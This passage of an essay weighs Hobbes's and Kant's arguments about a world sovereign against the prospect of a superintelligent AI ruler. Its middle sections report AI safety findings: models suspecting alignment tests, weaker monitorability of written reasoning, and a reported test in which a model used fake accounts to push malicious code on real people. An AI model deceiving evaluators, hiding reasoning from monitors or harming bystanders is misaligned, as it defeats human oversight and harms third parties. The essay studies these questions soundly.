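The advantage is smaller if the machine changes. AI developers regularly replace their models, and a ruler that improved itself would face a succession at every new version. Hobbes thought the present sovereign must always choose the next one, and AIs already do some of the work of building their successors. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model. People at Anthropic still decide what to build and release, but a sovereign machine would make those decisions too.

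A machine ruler that replaces itself with new versions might not pass on its aims correctly every time. If each version had a 99% chance of passing them on intact, a hundred versions in a row would have about a 37% chance of doing so. A superintelligence would have strong reason to be more careful than that, because a successor with different aims would work against its own. Still, the people who authorised the first version could end up with a ruler they had never considered.

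Mortality also matters because Hobbes's subjects may obey someone else once their sovereign can no longer protect them. A machine that attacked its subjects would release them from their duty to obey, but under a singleton they would have no other protector and no strength of their own. A machine that kept them alive but ruled badly in every other way would never release them, and it could outlast any human dynasty.

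### Choosing a ruler's aims

Hobbes opens *Leviathan* by comparing the state to a watch, as something people build for a purpose. He could design the sovereign's office but not the man who held it, who had his own passions and relatives to favour. Developers of a machine ruler might be able to design both. They could try to build a machine with no relatives to enrich and no love of glory, whose only aim was what Hobbes called the business of the state, *salus populi*, or the people's safety.

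If a machine ruler could be built to want the right things, that would make up for much of what the argument from Hobbes loses elsewhere. A ruler that wanted its subjects to flourish would have a reason to look after them even if it didn't depend on their taxes. A ruler that wanted to stay within its limits might also escape Hobbes's regress of judges, because it could judge itself, although Locke's complaint about rulers who judge their own cases would still apply whenever the meaning of a limit was in doubt.

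Even developers who could give a machine any aim they liked would find it difficult to choose one. A machine whose only aim was to keep people alive might lock everyone indoors. Hobbes saw this problem and explained in Chapter XXX that by safety he meant the contentments of life as well as bare survival. A king could interpret that phrase from his own human experience, while a machine would have to learn what it covers.

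Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they intend. They reward it for certain behaviour and hope that it learns the aim behind that behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by training models on ethical dilemmas that resembled one of their own safety tests. The models then misbehaved much less on that test but did no better on separate audits. The researchers considered such training risky because it can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

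They had more success with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on this material improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the ones it described. But Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He found that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for a world ruler because it would spend nearly all its time in situations that nobody had trained it for.

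### Testing a ruler that suspects a test

People unsure what aims they had given a machine might watch it to find out. But a human candidate for power can pretend to be honest for years, and AI poses the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, studied a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

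This figure makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose that a misaligned model misbehaves half the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests without misbehaving. If it suspects 96% of the tests, it misbehaves in only 2% of them and has about a 67% chance of passing all 20. The figure does not show that the model was hiding anything, though. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and most are just as honest outside the exam hall.

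Someone who initially thought the model equally likely to be aligned or misaligned would be about 60% confident that it was aligned after 20 perfect results. Two hundred perfect results would raise this to about 98%, provided that a misaligned model still failed to recognise one test in 25. If it recognised every test, perfect results would not raise confidence at all. In the earlier example where misaligned rule was far worse than ordinary life, people needed to be 92% sure that a ruler was aligned before they accepted it.

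*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the same model's internal activations during its own automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a definite choice in 43% of the transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, since a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

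Asking a model about its intentions isn't a reliable substitute for watching it. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

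Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. People choosing a machine ruler would need to settle this kind of disagreement, which two expert organisations with access to the models have not been able to do.

Monitors can also read the reasoning that a model writes out, which may reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out. This check is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let people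 monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Some evidence also supports optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods greatly reduced the faults, and the improvement held on a test not used in training, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

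The essay *Alignment is not solved* draws a larger conclusion from progress of this kind. It argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an automated researcher as good as a human, and that such researchers are now in sight. That may be right, but the argument assumes humans could solve the problem. People would also have to rely on AI researchers whose own aims they would need to check.

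In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but worried about later ones. He thought it a close call whether he would rather trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection or what an average person would want, and said he would probably choose Claude. This comparison matters to a defender of machine rule because kings were never chosen for their good values, and some were much worse than average. But Hubinger was comparing an AI that people could still correct with a person who did not rule the world.

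Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, so their agents could check whether a fix had worked. Nobody has such a measure for how an AI will treat people once it no longer needs them and they can't switch it off, and the only complete test would be to put it in that position.

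## Kant's objection that a world state becomes a despotism

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) objected to any world ruler, even one who started out meaning well. He thought that anyone with supreme power is likely to abuse it, and that a ruler of the whole world would be harder to restrain than a ruler of one country.

### Kant's two warnings

Kant agreed with Hobbes that people without a common power live in a condition of war. In a 1793 essay known as *Theory and Practice*, he extended this argument to states, writing that constant wars must finally push them, even against their will, into a shared system of law for the whole world. But if this kind of peace would endanger freedom even more than war, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", he thought states should instead form a federation with no single head. He added that such despotism had already arisen more than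 once in states that grew too large.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant made the objection unconditional. He wrote that independent neighbouring states are in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but that even this is better than one power outgrowing the rest and absorbing them into a "universal monarchy". He argued that laws weaken as a government extends further, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and then collapses into anarchy. While it lasts, such a despotism keeps a kind of peace by draining everyone's energy. Kant wanted a peace maintained by a balance among lively rivals.

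If Kant was right, premise 4 of the argument from Hobbes is false for the world as a whole, because life under a superior power would be worse than the conflict it ended.

Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, cites the historian Franz Bosbach, who found that eighteenth-century writers used "universal monarchy" for any supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of every state in Europe, whether or not a king held it. Kant's warning therefore covers an elected world parliament and, by the same reasoning, an AI.

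Kant also uses "despotism" in a special sense. He distinguishes who holds supreme power from how they use it. Government is *republican* if one group makes the laws and another carries them out. It is *despotic* if the ruler does both, and so treats the public will as a private will. On this definition, a king can govern in a republican way and a democracy can be a despotism. Suppose all the citizens of a town meet to ban carts from the market square, and then vote, case by case, on whom to fine. They can fine an unpopular farmer and excuse his neighbour for the same offence, so the farmer's treatment depends on the crowd's mood rather than on the law.

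Fang distinguishes two levels of despotism in Kant. At the first level, there are no reliable public laws, because whoever applies them can change them at any moment. At the second, there are public laws and separate branches of government, but the laws serve the private interests of those in power, and not everybody could reasonably accept them. A kind ruler who makes up the rules from day to day avoids the second fault but not the first.

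A kind ruler can also be succeeded by a bad one. Kant asks who ever governed better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius. Yet Domitian succeeded Titus, and Commodus succeeded Marcus Aurelius, although both heirs were known to be unfit early enough to be excluded. Kant concludes that one ruler's good government proves nothing about the constitution.

### Why a world ruler would be harder to restrain

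Kant gives four reasons to expect a world state to become a despotism. He never lists them together, and they do not all depend on one another.

Kant hardly explains why laws weaken as a state grows, but his readers would have found the effect of distance obvious. In the 1790s a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta, and orders passed through many officials who could ignore or twist them. If each level of officials carries out 90% of what it hears from the level above, the fifth level carries out only about 59% of the original order.

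Kant relied on public argument, more than on elections, to restrain rulers. He called the freedom to publish the only safeguard of the people's rights. Fang explains that Kant expected people to argue about laws that affect them, partly out of self-interest and partly out of a love of honour, and so learn to judge those laws for themselves. A ruler who can foresee that an unjust law will turn everyone against him has good reason not to announce it. In a world state, Fang argues, most decisions would be too distant and abstract for people to see how they were affected. A few intellectuals might still follow them, but a ruler could ignore their criticism if nobody else was listening.

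In a 1786 essay, Kant wrote that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because a ruler with enemies needs a rich country, and people will not build up trade and industry without some freedom. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, about 20,000 French Protestants moved to Brandenburg, whose ruler wanted their skills. A world ruler would not risk losing skilled people to a rival state, because there would be none.

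In *Theory and Practice*, Kant described a paternal government, which treats its subjects like children who must wait for the head of state to decide how they should be happy. He called it "the greatest despotism thinkable". Fang thinks a world state would lead to the same condition, because people who take no part in public affairs never learn to manage them.

Fang supports the claim about participation with a 2020 review of research on towns and cities, which found that people in larger communities take less part in local politics. But findings about towns and cities are weak evidence about a world state, and size is not the only influence on participation. About 60% of registered voters voted in the 2024 British general election, while local elections in Britain often attract only about a third. People seem to take more interest in a distant government when it has more power over them.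 This gives some support to the case for a world state, although Kant had in mind much more than voting every few years.

### What Kant was rejecting

Scholars disagree about whether Kant rejected every world state or only some ways of creating one. The answer affects how much of his objection applies to a machine that people freely chose.

Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant opposed forcing states into a union. In the 1780s Kant thought states should leave the state of nature just as individuals do, but he later noticed a difference. Individuals in the state of nature have no law to lose, so even a despotic state is an improvement for them. Citizens of existing states already have some law and may have some rights, so a conqueror who united the world could destroy a well-governed republic along with the tyrannies.

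Kleingeld thinks Kant's objection is about self-government rather than the risk of a bad result. If risk were the whole objection, free states would be entitled to force a tyranny into their union, since its people would probably gain, but Kant did not accept this. People may want to be rid of their dictator without wanting to join a particular union on its founders' terms, and anyone who decides for them treats them as children. On this reading, Kant's ideal is still a federation with power to enforce its laws, provided that states join it willingly.

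In *Kant and the Law of War* (2021), Arthur Ripstein reads Kant's remark about soulless despotism as an attack on colonialism. This reading fits the rest of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, which condemns European powers for treating inhabited lands as if nobody owned them.

Fang rejects both readings. Kant admitted that most states began in violence but still thought they could reform, so whether a state is despotic depends on how its ruler governs now, not on how it began. Fang concludes that Kant would have opposed even a world state that people founded voluntarily and organised as a republic, because it would lack the pressures that push ordinary states to improve.

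The passage in *Toward Perpetual Peace* supports Kleingeld's reading in that it describes one power absorbing the others by conquest, and a few pages earlier Kant calls a world republic correct in theory. But the reason he gives, that laws weaken as government expands, supports Fang's, because it applies however the expansion happened. The passage in *Theory and Practice* fits Fang's reading even better, because there the danger comes from a constitution that states adopt to escape war, without any conquest. The two readings also conflict less than they seem to, since Kleingeld is mainly defending a union whose members remain states, while Fang is mainly attacking a single state that replaces them.

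On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's objection to an AI ruler would depend on who had agreed to it. He would reject a superintelligence that a company built and put in charge without such agreement, even if it was meant to benefit everyone and governed well. On Fang's reading, Kant would object even if all 8 billion people had agreed.

### Dividing power between levels

Federalists answer much of this objection by arguing that a world government could be limited to a few matters, such as disarmament, and leave the rest to national and local governments. Citizens would still argue about schools and taxes in their own languages, and few world laws would need to reach a distant village.

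India shows that Kant underestimated how large a free state can be. It has more than 1.4 billion people, more than the whole world had in 1795, and most of its governments since independence have come to power through competitive elections. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975 and jailed her opponents, but voters removed her in 1977. This record is good evidence against Kant's worry about distance, but because India has powerful neighbours, it offers almost no evidence about what happens when a ruler has no rivals.

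Fang doubts that local self-government would be enough. While people were busy running their towns, the central rulers could quietly change the basic principles of the system. Kant's theory of sovereignty also leaves local governments only the powers that the supreme authority gives them, and he denied that a constitution could authorise anyone to resist that authority. Federalists can reject this part of Kant's theory, which resembles Hobbes's argument against limits on the sovereign, and the American constitution counts against both.

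A harder problem is that a central government may take away the lower levels' powers. The German states had their own parliaments when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and a law abolished them exactly a year later. Member states of a world federation could resist such a move only if they kept some armed strength, but then they could also resist disarmament. Clark and Sohn's plan, which left countries with lightly armed police, would have done much more to protect the world from its member states than to protect those states from the world government.

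### A ruler that distance does not weaken

Distance is the one of Kant's four reasons that a machine ruler would most clearly overcome. A message can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and a superintelligence could put a copy of itself in every town hall, so it would not need five levels of officials who each lose a tenth of an order. Fang accepts that technology may solve the problem of governing a large territory, but he points out that rulers usually have more reason and more resources than citizens to use new technology.

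Without that premise, Kant's prediction of collapse also loses its support. He expected a soulless despotism to end in anarchy because its laws would stop working. A machine whose laws worked equally well everywhere could remain a despotism indefinitely.

Getting rid of officials also removes a ruler's need to govern by public rules. Kant thought a monarchy had a better chance of becoming a republic than a direct democracy did. Fang explains that a monarch has to govern through other people and must give them rules to follow. Once the rules are public and officials apply them, the monarch's private wishes have begun to turn into law. A superintelligence that acted through its own copies would not need to write anything down for them. It could make a rule, apply it and drop it within a second, which would be despotism at Fang's first level even if every decision were kind.

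Designers could try to restore the separation of powers by having one AI make the laws, a second carry them out, and a third judge disputes. But Kant required the lawmaker and the executive to be different persons, and three copies of the same model probably would not qualify. They would tend to make the same mistakes and might easily cooperate against everyone else. Three models with different training would come closer to meeting the requirement. But if they were independent, they could disagree about who had the final decision, and Hobbes's argument for a single sovereign would apply to them.

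Kant had a further reason for distrusting rulers that might not apply to machines. In a 1784 essay, he wrote that a human being is an animal who needs a master, because people misuse their freedom, but that the master is also human and so needs a master too. He called this the most difficult problem and thought people could solve it only approximately. A superintelligence would be the first nonhuman candidate, and if it had no wish to exempt itself from the law, it might be the just master that Kant thought nobody could find.

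Kant's remedy for human rulers was a public able to judge and criticise them, rather than a better master. That remedy works poorly against a machine. Kant's ruler avoids unjust laws because he can foresee resistance, but resistance would not threaten a machine that runs its own factories and defences. Public criticism could therefore inform it but not restrain it. A well-aligned AI might listen to everyone, and it could ask all 8 billion people for their opinion every day in their own languages, which no human government could do. But whether their answers had any effect would depend entirely on the AI's good will.

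People might also understand less of what they were discussing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run these fields will be too complicated. Kant thought that people learn to judge public affairs by taking part in them. If Harari is right, people could gradually lose that ability under governments that were still formally their own, before anyone had handed power to a machine.

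### No rivals and no refuge

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists several limits on the damage a bad state can do, all of which come from outside that state.

| Outside check | Historical example |
|---|---|
| Other states overtake it | The Soviet economy fell behind the West's, and Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms in 1985 |
| Other states invade | Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 |
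| People leave | Roughly 3 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 |
| Foreign technology arrives | Japan imported railways and telegraphs after opening its ports in the 1850s |
| Foreign societies set an example | Most East Germans could watch West German television |

These checks are slow and often fail. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people before Vietnam invaded. The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948, even though it has a rich, free neighbour that shares its language. Some of the checks are also forms of the conflict that a singleton is supposed to end. A defender of world government could fairly say that invasion is a terrible way to correct a bad government and that people would be better off not needing it.

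But a singleton would lose all five at once, and for everyone. Edward Gibbon described something close to this in the first volume of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). In the Europe of his day, he wrote, a tyrant's enemy could slip across a nearby border and find safety, a new fortune and the freedom to complain. A Roman had nowhere to flee, because once a single man ruled the empire, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". Gibbon thought people could be happy in such an empire, and he considered the period that ended with Marcus Aurelius the happiest in human history. His point was that they had no escape when a tyrant like Commodus, the next emperor, came to power.

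The Roman Empire had neighbours, such as Parthia, that a fugitive could sometimes reach, but Bostrom's singleton would have none. A machine could also search for fugitives much more thoroughly than a Roman emperor whose orders travelled on horseback.

As a partial substitute, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies under its rule, so that people could move between them and see which ones did well. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was a little like this. The government forbade people to leave the country from 1635 and allowed very little foreign trade for more than two centuries, but it left local lords in charge of about 260 domains, which competed in crafts and learning. Japan was peaceful for most of that time, cities grew and many people learned to read, so a state with few foreign competitors need not become soulless. But no one could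 escape the shogun's law, which punished Christians with death, and the reforms that ended this order began only after American warships arrived in 1853.

Bostrom's remedy also depends on the singleton already being good. Variety among its provinces would help a singleton find and correct its mistakes if it wanted to, but if it stopped wanting to, it could close the borders between them, much as the German government abolished its states' parliaments.

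### How long a despotism could last

Kant thought a world despotism would eventually collapse. The economist Bryan Caplan was less optimistic in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited. Caplan looked at how the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to continue in the same way and both countries could see richer and freer societies elsewhere. Popular revolt played little part while the regimes were at their harshest.

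Caplan therefore thought that a totalitarian government would last longest if it covered the whole world and solved the problem of succession. He gave a 5% chance that such a government would appear within a thousand years and then last for another thousand or more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses and the exact figures mean little, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how important he thought rival states were in keeping despotism temporary.

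A despotism can last much longer when several checks on it disappear, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each year a despotism has a 2% chance of falling to foreign pressure, a 2% chance of softening when its leader changes, and a 1% chance of ending through revolt. It then has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. Without foreign pressure, that chance rises to about 5%. If the ruler is also a machine that never has to be replaced, only revolt can end the despotism, and the chance rises to about 37%. If surveillance then cuts the risk of revolt to 0.1% a year, the despotism has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

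A machine could still fail in ways that a human dynasty could not, such as through a software fault or a mistake in upgrading itself. There is no record from which to estimate how often that would happen. People under a bad machine ruler might hope for a malfunction, but it could easily make things worse, especially if they depended on the machine for food and electricity.

### The objection in 2025 and 2026

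Several people in the technology industry have made versions of Kant's objection, mostly without mentioning him. The investor Peter Thiel warned against a one-world state in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn. He argued that fear of nuclear war, climate change and AI could lead people to accept a global government that promised them peace and safety. He called this danger the Antichrist. He said such a government would want to monitor every computer to control AI.

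Thiel's target is the human government that people might create to prevent an AI from taking charge of the world, rather than such an AI itself. Bostrom's proposals for preventing catastrophe would come close to what Thiel fears. But not every international rule on AI leads to a world state. An agreement to inspect large data centres would give inspectors much less power than a body that recorded every keystroke would have. Douthat pointed out that a world tyrant might use the kind of surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in. Thiel replied that this was not what he thought he was doing.

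In 2026 the argument turned to rule by AI itself. Teslo describes a conversation with someone building advanced AI at a large company. He expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everybody dying. This is a modern form of Hobbes's choice between a sovereign and war. Teslo objects that people in such a world would be well looked after but would no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would be asked to agree. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another, which resembles Kant's concern about what happens to adults when somebody else does everything for them.

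Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, raised a related complaint in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governing bodies. He said people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable" but did not agree that it was good. The following month he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

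If Ball is right about the industry, its members have stopped asking about consent, which Kant thought mattered most, because people do not usually seek consent for something they regard as inevitable. The belief that it is inevitable could also help make itself true, because many of those who hold it are building the systems in question. Wendt's forecast of a world state raised the same problem, but political scientists could not create one by themselves.

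Dario Amodei has stated the objection more directly than any other head of an AI company. Castro reports that he compared rule by AI with autocracy and argued that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up self-determination, even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He welcomed much of the latter, with limits in some cases, such as when AI helps to build its own successors without enough human supervision.

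That distinction is clear for driving a car but much less clear for drafting a law, advising a judge or setting a budget, which are tasks but also parts of governing. A parliament that approved whatever its AI drafted because no member could find a fault would keep its formal authority but make very few decisions.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" in November. At the end of that month, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also say that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is close to Kant's belief that rivals keep one another in check. Hobbes would have noticed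 that the same competition gives each company a reason to hurry.

Critics doubt that statements like these would change much. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since limits that evolve with the technology might never stop anyone. Castro reports that Amodei made a similar complaint about rivals, accusing unnamed executives of talking about human control without substantially changing what their companies were building.

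Mowshowitz goes further and includes Anthropic in the criticism. He thinks most AI companies know the public does not want a handover, have no better plan, and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping that people and wiser AIs will work something out later. The criticism is fair, because anyone who rejects handover still has to explain how people would control something much more capable than themselves. But it doesn't answer the objection, since the lack of a better plan may be a reason not to build superintelligence at all.

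### Whether good rule could still wrong people

Suppose a singleton AI is fully aligned and makes better decisions than any parliament, and nobody is poor or afraid. Most of Kant's predictions would then be false, and his only remaining objection would be that people had lost something they were entitled to.

Kant's remarks on paternal government suggest that he would object even to a machine that ruled well. If it assigned everyone a job and chose well for 95 people in 100, while only 60 in 100 chose well for themselves, he would still say that it had no right to choose. He held that people have a right to pursue happiness in their own way as long as they leave others free to do the same. Subjects have usually also been able to argue for freedom on the grounds that their human rulers were incompetent, but they could not use that argument against a superintelligence.

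In a footnote on equality, Kant imagines a ruler far above humanity, the most sublime being in the world apart from God. If he and that being each do their duty in their own positions, he sees no reason why he should only obey while the other only commands. Being wiser would make such a being worth listening to, but would not by itself give it authority.

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a related point in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. This example would lose much of its force against a perfectly aligned machine if it were certain that the machine could not turn cruel. Kant's objection to paternal rule would still apply, because it concerns who decides rather than whether the ruler might become cruel.

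Kant's principles leave some room for a defender of machine rule. He defines lawful freedom as having to obey only those laws to which a person *could* have consented, which is weaker than requiring that they did consent. An AI could work out which laws everyone could reasonably accept and enact only those. It would then meet the standard that Fang finds in Kant for the content of laws, perhaps more reliably than any elected parliament. Such an AI would also have to leave people a great deal of liberty, because most people would not consent to a law that assigned them jobs. On Kant's terms, the most defensible machine ruler is therefore a modest one that protects rights, like Bostrom's barely noticeable enforcer, rather than one that arranges the world as it sees fit.

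Kant's view of the state of nature is a second reason his objection might not apply to a singleton AI. As Kleingeld explains, he thought that any system of law, even a despotic one, is better than none. He could object to a despotic world state because existing states already provide some law. If uncontrolled competition to build AI were about to destroy those states, he could no longer object on that ground, and he might have to accept a ruler for the same reason Hobbes did. Amodei's "never" is stricter. Few people would keep to it if they were certain that the alternative was extinction, although those who ask others to give up self-government can rarely offer that certainty.

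Kant's objection also depends largely on whether people could reverse the handover. Bostrom allows for a singleton whose inhabitants, or their elected representatives, decide its goals. If they could replace the machine whenever they liked, it would be an official with unusual abilities, and Kant would have little reason to call it a despot. But the people would then keep the final authority and could still quarrel over how to use it. To end those quarrels by handing authority to the machine, they would have to give up the power to replace it.

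The people who agreed to a permanent handover would also be deciding for everyone born afterwards. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant argued that clergymen may not bind themselves and their successors for ever to a fixed creed, because no generation may prevent the next from correcting earlier errors. Every constitution binds people who never voted for it, but later generations can amend or overthrow it. People born after the handover could do neither, however happy they were.

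## Whether peace needs a single ruler at all

Nobody would have to make such an irreversible choice if rivals could keep the peace among themselves. According to the third premise of the argument from Hobbes, they cannot, because only a superior power can enforce their promises. Yet some rivals have lived at peace for decades without such a power, for reasons that may or may not still hold after superintelligence arrives.

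### Retaliation as an enforcer

Hobbes himself gave one reason to keep promises that depends on reputation and doesn't require a sovereign. In Chapter XV of *Leviathan*, he answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that people will not knowingly take a promise-breaker into their alliance, and that nobody can expect to survive alone.

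Game theorists make the argument exact by having the same two parties meet repeatedly. Each period has the payoffs of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma: 4 for attacking a peaceful rival, 3 for mutual peace, 1 for mutual war and 0 for the victim. Suppose each side keeps the peace until the other attacks, then fights forever. Let *w* be the weight a party gives to the next period compared with the present one. It is below 1 because people care less about later years and because the relationship might end.

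Lasting peace is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). An attack brings 4 once and then 1 in every later period, or 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by 1 − *w* turns them into averages per period, and peace is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4 − 3*w*, that is, when *w* ≥ 1/3.

Even a party that cares only a third as much about next year as about this year has no reason to attack first.

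In the model, peace is possible without a ruler but not guaranteed. Constant war is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to stop fighting. The threat works only if each side can tell that an attack has happened and who made it, and one false alarm would start an endless war. Real rivals often do better with milder retaliation. Robert Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that opposing units on the Western Front in the First World War often avoided shooting at each other, because each could take revenge the next day. Their commanders ended these truces by ordering raids.

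Retaliation also requires the victim to survive. Suppose that an attack succeeds for good with probability *q*, and that the winner then gets 4 in every period. If the attack fails, lasting war follows as before. Peace now holds only when

3 ≥ 4*q* + (1 − *q*)(4 − 3*w*), that is, when *q* ≤ 1 − 1/(3*w*).

At a weight of 0.9, peace holds only if *q* is below about 0.63. More patience raises this limit only slightly, because it can never exceed 2/3.

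Peace becomes fragile well before that limit if each side suspects the other. The table below uses a weight of 0.9 and assumes that neither side wins for good if both attack at once. Lasting peace is worth 3 per period throughout.

| Chance that an attack wins for good | Average per period from attacking a peaceful rival | Risk of attack above which striking first is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 94% |
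| 0.3 | 2.1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 11% |

AI might raise *q* because a superintelligence could remove the victim's means of retaliation. A nuclear power that strikes first today must expect retaliation from submarines it cannot find. A superintelligence might locate the submarines, disable the networks that command them or design a defence against their missiles, and its owner could then stop the loser from ever catching up. The danger would be nearly as great if a leader wrongly believed that a superintelligence could do this.

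AI could also lower *w*. If leaders think there is a 50% chance each year that retaliation will stop mattering, *w* cannot exceed 0.5, and peace holds only while *q* is below 1/3.

### Kant's league

Kant hoped to make peace last by changing the states themselves as well as their incentives. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he wanted every state to become a republic, because citizens who have to fight a war, pay for it and repair the damage will hesitate to start one. A ruler who owns the state can declare war for trivial reasons without giving up his banquets or palaces. The republics would form a league to protect one another's freedom, with no common laws and no power to compel its members. Kant expected the league to grow gradually around a powerful republic as neighbouring states joined.

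Critics have long objected that such a league makes no practical difference. Kleingeld replies that it is meant as a first step. Kant thought that states had a duty to join and that the league could restrain their hostility even while they refused anything stronger. In terms of the assurance game, regular dealings among members could give moderates the confidence they lack.

Kant wrote that even with the league, there would be a constant danger of war breaking out. Kleingeld points to a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) where Kant says that the rights of states remain provisional until they form a universal union. So Kant agreed with Hobbes that lasting peace needs common law, but he thought states could reduce the danger for a long time without it.

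Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against one another, which supports Kant's hope. Michael Doyle pointed this out in 1983 and explained it partly by Kant's theory. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that shared democracy, trade and membership of international organisations were each associated with fewer military disputes between states.

David Spiro objected in 1994 that wars are so rare that chance might explain the peace between democracies. If any two countries had a 1-in-1,000 chance of war each year, 500 yearly observations of democratic pairs would have about a 61% chance of including no war. This objection is strongest for the nineteenth century, when there were few democracies. There have been many more since 1945, but Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued that common interests during the Cold War, more than democracy, kept them at peace.

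Christopher Layne looked instead at crises in which democracies nearly fought. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and Layne argued that France backed down because it was weaker. Some cases are also doubtful, such as the 1999 fighting in Kargil between India and Pakistan, which both had elected governments. Democracies do rarely fight each other, but nobody has shown that democracy alone is the reason.

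Even if Kant was right about republics, his league would exclude China, one of the two leading rivals in AI, because it is not a republic by his definition. Automation could also weaken the mechanism he relied on, because a government with robot soldiers would need less support from its citizens to fight a war.

### Mutual restraint without a centre

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that there is a third kind of order besides anarchy and rule by a single ruler. He calls it *negarchy*, an arrangement of mutual restraints that prevents both anarchy and hierarchy. Deudney thinks anarchy is dangerous because nothing restrains the parties from attacking one another, and hierarchy because nothing restrains the ruler. He also thinks anarchy becomes more dangerous as weapons become more destructive.

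His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up independent foreign policies and accepted federal courts, but they kept their own militias. In 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, far too few to rule the country by force. The states were therefore neither independent powers nor subjects of a Hobbesian sovereign.

A similar restraint can apply to a single weapon. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that needed both a British and an American officer to launch them. Each government could stop a launch by doing nothing, so neither had to be stronger than the other for this to work.

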